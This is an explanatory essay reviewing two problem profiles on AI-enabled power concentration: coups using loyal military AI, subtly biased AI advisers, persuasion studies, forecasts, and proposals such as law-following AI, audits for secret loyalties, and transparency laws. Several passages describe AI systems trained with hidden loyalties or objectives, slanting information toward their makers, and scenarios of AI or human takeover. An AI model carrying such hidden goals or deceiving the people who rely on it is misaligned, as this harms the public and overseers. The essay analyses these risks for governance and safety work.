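Companies and governments could concentrate power deliberately by hiding what their systems can do, training AI advisers to favour their makers, or using AI to lobby each legislator individually. Power could also concentrate without a plot if the world changes faster than people can follow and only the richest have AI good enough to make sense of it. Other urgent issues, such as unemployment, war or the rights of AI systems, could take up everyone's attention. Powerful people who noticed what was happening might accept a share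 of the new wealth and keep quiet.

Qureshi doubted that people would trust an AI system's account of the company that made it. Hadshar agreed that very obvious bias might do little harm, because people would stop using the systems. She was more worried about bias mild enough that people would tolerate it, especially if journalists and judges came to depend on AI to keep up with events. In her forum post she suggested that this might be the point of no return, since people who can't understand what is happening will probably lose every later contest. She had found surprisingly little research on how it would work.

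Better evidence about persuasion now comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. AI was also better at raising real donations to charity, with an estimated gain of 17 to 26 points over a control group, compared with 6.6 for the canvassers. The paper also found that AI beat elite competitive debaters.

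These results count against one of the hopes in Hadshar's profile, that AI might not be much more persuasive than humans. They are weaker evidence for her larger fear, because the experiments measured conversations designed to change someone's mind or get a donation, whereas she imagines slightly slanted advice on many subjects over many years. Outside the experiments, people would also hear from other sides, which could use AI too. The results would matter most for power concentration if one group had much more persuasive systems than its opponents.

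### How the routes combine

Hadshar doubts that epistemic interference alone could produce extreme power concentration, and is most worried about several routes operating together. Whoever seizes a government can direct money and information, money buys the influence needed for a power grab, and a confused public is less able to resist either. Davidson gave the example of American AI companies, which compete to sell their services abroad, keeping prices down and letting other countries share the benefits. A dictator in Washington could order them all to charge extortionate prices, so a power grab in one country might help that country outgrow the rest of the world.

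The routes differ in how much they depend on an intelligence explosion. A company would need a very big intelligence explosion to build a robot army in secret, and outgrowing the rest of the world would probably take quite a big one too. A head of state who wants obedient military AI doesn't need one, and could buy the AI from several competing companies if none of them refused. Governments could also become dependent on AI revenue gradually. Epistemic interference might matter more in a slower world, because people would have longer to use it to gain power. Hadshar would worry much less if life continued to change at today's pace, but she doesn't think that is likely.

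### How likely and how soon

Hadshar's profile gives some inputs for estimating the risk, but no overall probability. The main input is a survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for automating all occupations was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two questions are very similar, and the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI.

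Recent forecasts give much earlier dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean an AI system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. That is a higher bar than Apex's breakthrough, and they expect it two years earlier. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

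Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

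This makes Hadshar's premise about a feedback loop in AI research more credible, but doesn't show that one developer will get far ahead. A company that doubled its pace would gain a year on its rivals every year if they didn't speed up, but they may be speeding up too. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A narrow lead would make it harder for one company to overpower everyone else, but would give less protection against a small group of executives from several companies, or the committee of a joint project, making the decisions together. Automating white-collar work also doesn't provide the robots that many of the military scenarios require.

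Davidson has given a number for coups alone. In the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), he guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was about 10%. He put the risk of a coup without AI at around 2%, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He repeated the 10% to AXRP a few weeks later, calling it "very made up". He thought it likely that a few companies would control superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to increase their influence somewhat. But he gave only about a 40% chance that someone would attempt something as flagrant as a secret loyalty, and about a 40% chance that the attempt would work.

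Multiplying two steps at 40% gives 16%, before accounting for the steps Davidson considered likely. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the president. He thought the danger was greater in China and Russia, whose leaders already have most of the power they would need. His 10% estimate is compatible with Clare's 0.3% for stable totalitarianism, because a government formed by a successful coup could fall a few years later.

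### What would be bad about it

Hadshar relies mainly on the common-sense view that a handful of people shouldn't decide everyone's future. Most people would strongly object to that, and she thinks this counts for a lot. She considers the more specific arguments less robust. Rulers without checks on their power have committed many of history's worst atrocities, such as the Khmer Rouge's killing of a quarter of all Cambodians. People willing to seize power may be unusually cruel or selfish, and those who begin with good intentions would have little reason to keep them. She also takes seriously the possibility of mass starvation in a world without paid work, since rich countries already let people in poor ones die when preventing it would cost them little.

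Even kind rulers might waste much of what the future could offer. Fewer values and ways of life would survive, and the people in charge might never question their own beliefs. Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Davidson considers rule by ten people very bad but clearly better than rule by one, because ten can disagree and compromise.

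One commenter on the forum post was much more optimistic, arguing that people soon run out of things they want for themselves, so someone who controlled whole galaxies would have vast resources left over for altruism. The commenter also expected moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care little about, to prevent the worst suffering with little sacrifice. This might work if many people shared power, but under extreme concentration, most people who cared about preventing suffering would have nothing to trade. The commenter's evidence also concerns the preferences of ordinary people, while Hadshar expects power grabs to select for unusual ones.

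She thinks concentrated power would be hard to reverse. Strikes would achieve nothing if people had no jobs, and an uprising could not defeat an automated army. Several states might use AI to enforce a permanent agreement dividing the world's resources, so a dictatorship could survive without conquering its rivals. But she doubts that concentrated power would be permanent, because she suspects that people fail to imagine how things could change. Only extinction seems clearly irreversible to her. She doubts that even rule by AI systems would be permanent, since they might change their own values or encounter aliens.

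### Human rule and AI rule

Some researchers reject Hadshar's decision to treat human rulers separately from AI ones, and she reports two objections in *New 80k problem profile*. They argue that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so it might be impossible to tell at the time which were in charge. They also argue that even if this became clear, most of the future's value would be lost either way.

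The closest alternative is gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and others described in a paper. It has much the same causes as power concentration, since people lose their economic importance and AI shapes what they know. But power could pass to a very large number of AI systems without becoming concentrated, and in the extreme case humans would have no power at all. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment pay more attention to forces that nobody directs, while those who study coups focus on people who plan to seize power. Hadshar wants to consider both, though she suspects ambitious people will play a large part.

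The complaint applies well to her own scenario. By 2035, Apex's executives get their way through AI systems that write the proposals, judge them and filter the news. They rule only if those systems still act on the executives' goals, and the executives would have trouble checking this because they too depend on AI for information.

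## What the profiles propose, and the case against acting on them

Both profiles propose remedies meant to work before anyone has entrenched their rule. Clare's proposals mostly concern states and international institutions, while Hadshar's mostly concern AI systems and the companies that build them.

### Clare's four lines of work

Clare's profile starts with AI governance, the work of setting laws and norms for how people develop and use AI. He imagines countries eventually sharing institutions that monitor where anyone is building advanced AI and what it is for. These institutions might also be able to shut down a system remotely if a dictator got hold of it. Legal or technical limits on autonomous weapons could stop one person from commanding a large army of them.

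Clare also wants research into the dangers of global coordination. Researchers could design institutions that intrude on people's lives as little as possible, and work out which risks states can handle alone. He thinks national action is easier to arrange anyway.

Another option is to develop technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack or oppress them, an approach that the technologist Vitalik Buterin calls defensive accelerationism. Clare's examples include encryption, cybersecurity tools and software that detects manipulative content. Better protective equipment would also make it harder to coerce a country by threatening it with a biological weapon. Clare has doubts about some of these technologies. Good cybersecurity protects dissidents, but it could also help a totalitarian government stop other countries from disrupting a dangerous AI project on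 its territory.

Finally, people could protect democratic institutions. If fewer countries became totalitarian, there would be less chance of a totalitarian state gaining a decisive advantage through AI. This is the most familiar of Clare's proposals, and many think tanks already work on it.

### Who would control the inspectors

Clare's plan for AI governance could create the danger he wants to prevent. An institution that could find every advanced AI project and switch it off would need the power to overrule strong states. Anyone who captured it could disable their rivals' systems and keep their own running, which might give them a decisive advantage. A weaker institution would be less dangerous if captured, but it couldn't stop a determined government from misusing AI.

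Caplan worries that fear of pandemics, climate change and AI will lead governments to adopt policies, such as widespread surveillance, that totalitarians could easily take over. Clare agrees that this is a serious risk, but thinks the world may need strong institutions anyway. He would accept some danger of intrusive government, try to keep it small, and do more research on the trade-off. He admits that he doesn't know how to strike the balance.

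In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she thought a "Manhattan Project" for AI would probably be bad, particularly if it involved only the United States and one company, because no other country or developer could act as a check. A truly international project would represent more people, but it would put a great deal of power in a new institution. She doubted that anyone could design such an institution from scratch and have it stay accountable in a world transformed by AI.

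Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill favour a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that managed the global satellite network. An international body would govern AI but contract its development to several private companies with similar capabilities. Someone who captured the body would still have to deal with the companies. Hadshar acknowledged that a massive intelligence explosion could undo this by putting one company far ahead. The model also divides the development of AI more than its policing, so it only partly addresses the worry about captured inspectors.

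### Making AI less useful to plotters

Several of the proposals in Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours would make it harder to use AI systems to help with a power grab. Law-following AI, developed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, means training systems to obey the law even when the people in charge of them want something else. This would prevent a head of state from taking control by filling the army and civil service with personally loyal systems. Law-following systems would refuse an order to help cancel an election.

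A leader who controlled the legislature and the courts could get around this protection by making the order legal. Hadshar also warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

Audits would look for secret loyalties before a government deployed a system. Hadshar says the hidden objectives researchers have trained into models so far are very basic and easy to detect, so detecting them is weak evidence that audits would work against a skilled and well-funded plotter.

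Better information security inside AI companies would help at an earlier stage by making it harder for anyone to tamper with training or use the most powerful systems without permission. It would also slow the spread of AI capabilities to other companies, which could concentrate power somewhat, but Hadshar expects the benefit to be larger. Governments could support both measures through procurement rules that set out the safety checks a supplier must pass.

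### Spreading access and information

Other proposals would narrow the gap between those who have the best AI and everyone else. Hadshar wants developers to share their best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties such as Congress and auditors. She especially wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of the state that does. New data centres in democracies outside the United States would spread computing power among more countries. In the Apex story, council members with advisers from several independent suppliers might have noticed that the economic forecasts favoured Apex.

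Transparency rules would make companies disclose what their systems can do, how they are using them and what safeguards they have. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar suggests that knowing who is using which capabilities, and with how much computing power, might help against every route to concentrated power. Whistleblower protection would help expose what companies still concealed. But it depends on people inside the organisation seeing what happens, and Hadshar worries that AI systems with no good way of reporting wrongdoing will replace many of them.

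Hadshar's argument begins with human labour losing its value, and none of these measures would prevent that. She says it is unclear how much of the problem would remain if governments and companies adopted them all.

### Why Hadshar would start with reasoning tools

If Hadshar had to choose one area, she would choose helping people understand what is happening. She suggests building AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and publicly available tools that help courts and civil society act in their own interests. These tools could help people resist power grabs and the political influence of extreme wealth. They might also help with gradual disempowerment and other problems caused by AI, whereas an audit for secret loyalties is useful mainly against coups.

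Hadshar expects many power grabs to come at the end of a long, messy process, when the world already looks very different. Today's plans for protecting the US government from a coup might be useless against one carried out by a new kind of organisation made up of people and AI systems. Problems that arise sooner are easier to foresee, and only people can work on them now, whereas AI systems may be able to help with later ones.

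This is a good argument for choosing a broad aim while so much is uncertain, but it isn't evidence that any particular tool would work. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she was more confident in her objectives than in concrete interventions. A tool that helped citizens coordinate could also help plotters. People who relied on fact-checking systems built by the leading AI companies would be exposed to the subtle bias she fears.

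### Companies or governments

Some safeguards may only change who is most likely to seize power. Hadshar imagines a well-intentioned company that secretly builds a way to deactivate its AI systems if the government tries to use them in a coup. An auditor looking for secret loyalties finds the mechanism and has the company remove it. This prevents the company from using the mechanism to take over the country, but also from using it to stop a coup by the president.

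The audit reduces the total risk only if it lowers the danger from the company by more than it raises the danger from the government. Nobody knows the size of either effect, and the answer could change with each new president or chief executive. Government oversight of AI companies raises the same problem, because it makes a company coup harder but gives officials more control over the technology.

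Combining safeguards should help. If the AI systems also refused unlawful orders from anyone, the public would lose much less when the company gave up its secret switch. Hadshar compared the task to writing the US Constitution, in which each new check on power needed a check of its own until the framers judged the whole system balanced.

Qureshi asked whom we should trust if we had to choose between companies and governments. Hadshar didn't think there was a robust answer. She said some people would rather have Google than the US government as dictator of the world because they think Google would be more competent. Others prefer the government because it represents citizens and faces stronger checks. But a would-be dictator would try to weaken elections and courts, so they might not be much reason to trust a government after a power grab.

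### What has become law

Some of the measures Hadshar wants are now law in parts of the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, reports that the act will require safety frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

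These laws were not designed around power concentration. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A company that slowly gained influence over a government would not meet that definition, and a bloodless coup might not either. Its whistleblower protections are for employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so they might not cover another engineer who discovered that an AI had a secret loyalty. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to train AI to follow the law or to share their best systems with legislatures. And some of the most worrying scenarios begin with how the federal government equips its army, which no state can decide.

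### People and money

Clare estimated in 2024 that think tanks and similar bodies spend $10–100 million a year on protecting democratic institutions, which is only indirectly related to stable totalitarianism. He also considered counting military spending, since part of the almost $1.2 trillion that NATO countries spent on their armed forces in 2023 helps to deter totalitarian states. If even a small fraction of that money is well spent, one more person's effort matters much less. But Clare thought almost none of these institutions were considering a technological breakthrough that would make large-scale conquest possible again.

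Hadshar's figures are narrower. Besides the few dozen people she counted in the field, she knew of one public grant programme as of September 2025, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. She also lists organisations, such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, that have worked on the problem or shown an interest in it. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, still describes the work as coming largely from Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, plus scattered efforts elsewhere. Its author belongs to EuroSafeAI and wants more people to join the field.

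Funding for AI safety as a whole has grown quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that donors gave around $9 million in 2017, while Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. The $4 million programme is about 1% of Coefficient's 2025 total. The true gap is smaller, because some general safety research, such as work on auditing models, also makes power grabs harder.

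### Whether concentrated power might be safer

One argument against working on the problem is that concentrated power could reduce other dangers. A company with no competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. And if only one group had access to dangerous AI, terrorists couldn't use it to make biological weapons.

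If permanent rule by a few people would destroy a tenth of the future's value, and an AI takeover would destroy all of it, then a human takeover that removed the danger from AI would be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. But a human takeover might be the worse outcome, as Davidson suggests in "Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover", one of the essays Hadshar recommends. It also might not remove the danger from AI, because a new dictator could still lose control of the AI systems that had won the war.

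In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar replies that regulation, international agreements and technical progress offer other ways to reduce these dangers. She adds that the world would first have to get through the struggle for power, and competitors would have more reason to take risks with safety if the winner might control everything. Some measures avoid the trade-off. Audits, for example, can reveal both an AI system's own hidden goals and a loyalty that somebody planted. But she doesn't claim to know whether concentrated power would increase or reduce other AI risks overall.

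### How the work could backfire

Warnings about power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, prompt rivals to move first, or provoke opposition from those who expect to benefit from one. Hadshar recommends work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits, over detailed descriptions of how someone could take power.

Whether an idea is safe to publish depends partly on who might read it. Hadshar, who doesn't have a technical background, thinks she is unlikely to discover a technical method that the head of an AI company has missed. But she might think of something that hadn't occurred to a head of state in a country with little advanced AI, so she would be more careful about publishing ideas that such a leader could use.

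Another danger is that an angry campaign against "elites" could make the cause seem left-wing or right-wing and drive away half of its potential supporters. To avoid this, Hadshar advises being boring. That is in some tension with her wish for the public to understand the risk, since people rarely organise against something experts describe only in bland and abstract terms.

### Whether action is unnecessary or hopeless

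Power might stay widely distributed without special effort. AI might have only a modest effect on research, or rivals might quickly catch up with the leader. Voters, courts and the media might successfully defend their power. People who distrusted their own AI systems might be afraid to use them in a coup.

*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows On Theory, is less optimistic. It points out that computers have become smaller and more widely distributed since the 1970s, whereas progress in AI has depended on ever larger data centres. The few organisations that can afford these systems might capture all the economic value they create. The essay therefore suggests that concentration in a few organisations, or in AI itself, could be the "default path". But high costs alone wouldn't produce a single ruler, because several companies and governments can afford large data centres.

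The opposite objection is that nobody could stop the process. An enormous intelligence explosion might let one developer do whatever it liked, and many of those who stand to gain are already powerful. Hadshar replies that we don't yet know how strong these forces will be, and that most powerful people would also lose if one small group took control. The second point is weaker because she also expects many of these people to be distracted, misinformed or bought off. Her better argument is that hardly anyone has tried to solve the problem, so it is too early to call it hopeless.

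### Why most people should only keep it in mind

80,000 Hours gives the problem its highest rating but advises most people not to work on it directly yet. Hadshar explains that there are few jobs in the field and no interventions she would confidently recommend to large numbers of people. Careless work could also do harm. Because so few people work on the problem, one person can make an unusually large difference, for better or worse.

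Hadshar's advice is different for people with relevant skills and good judgement. She thinks working on this problem is likely to be their best option, and she would like more of them to work on law-following AI, audits, reasoning tools and policies that distribute power. Researchers who need to publish whatever they think is true may find the work a poor fit. Everyone else can watch for decisions made for other reasons that might give somebody too much power, especially if they work at an AI company or on AI policy.

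### The dispute over priority and a ban

Most published responses to the profile are comments on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and several people posted their comments on both. Outside these forums, writers have discussed the risk but said little about the profile itself.

In the comments on *New 80k problem profile*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, rated the risk as at least as great as that of AI takeover. The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027, and invited people to apply for funding to change careers to do so. But the grantmaker predicted that the first 50 people would have a hard time because so much basic work remained. The endorsement is notable because it came from inside a major funder, but it was one employee's opinion and came without a detailed argument.

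Another commenter, whom Hadshar addressed as Michael, criticised the profile for leaving out his preferred solution, a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that power could become dangerously concentrated even without superintelligence, so governments might have to ban AGI as well, perhaps by stopping AI development quite soon.

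Reistad, another writer on the forum, goes further, arguing that even AGI isn't necessary, because mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted policing need only less advanced systems. The essay *Keep The Future Human* supports closing off both superintelligence and AGI that people can't control, while continuing to build more limited AI tools. It still treats power concentration as a concern.

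Hadshar shows in her reply that a ban on superintelligence would be incomplete, but her other proposals are incomplete too, so this doesn't justify leaving a ban off the list. An effective ban could prevent the scenarios that require a very large intelligence explosion, but it would do little to stop a head of state from buying obedient military systems. Enforcing it worldwide would also require an inspection body that could find and shut down secret projects, and someone could take control of that body, as Clare fears.
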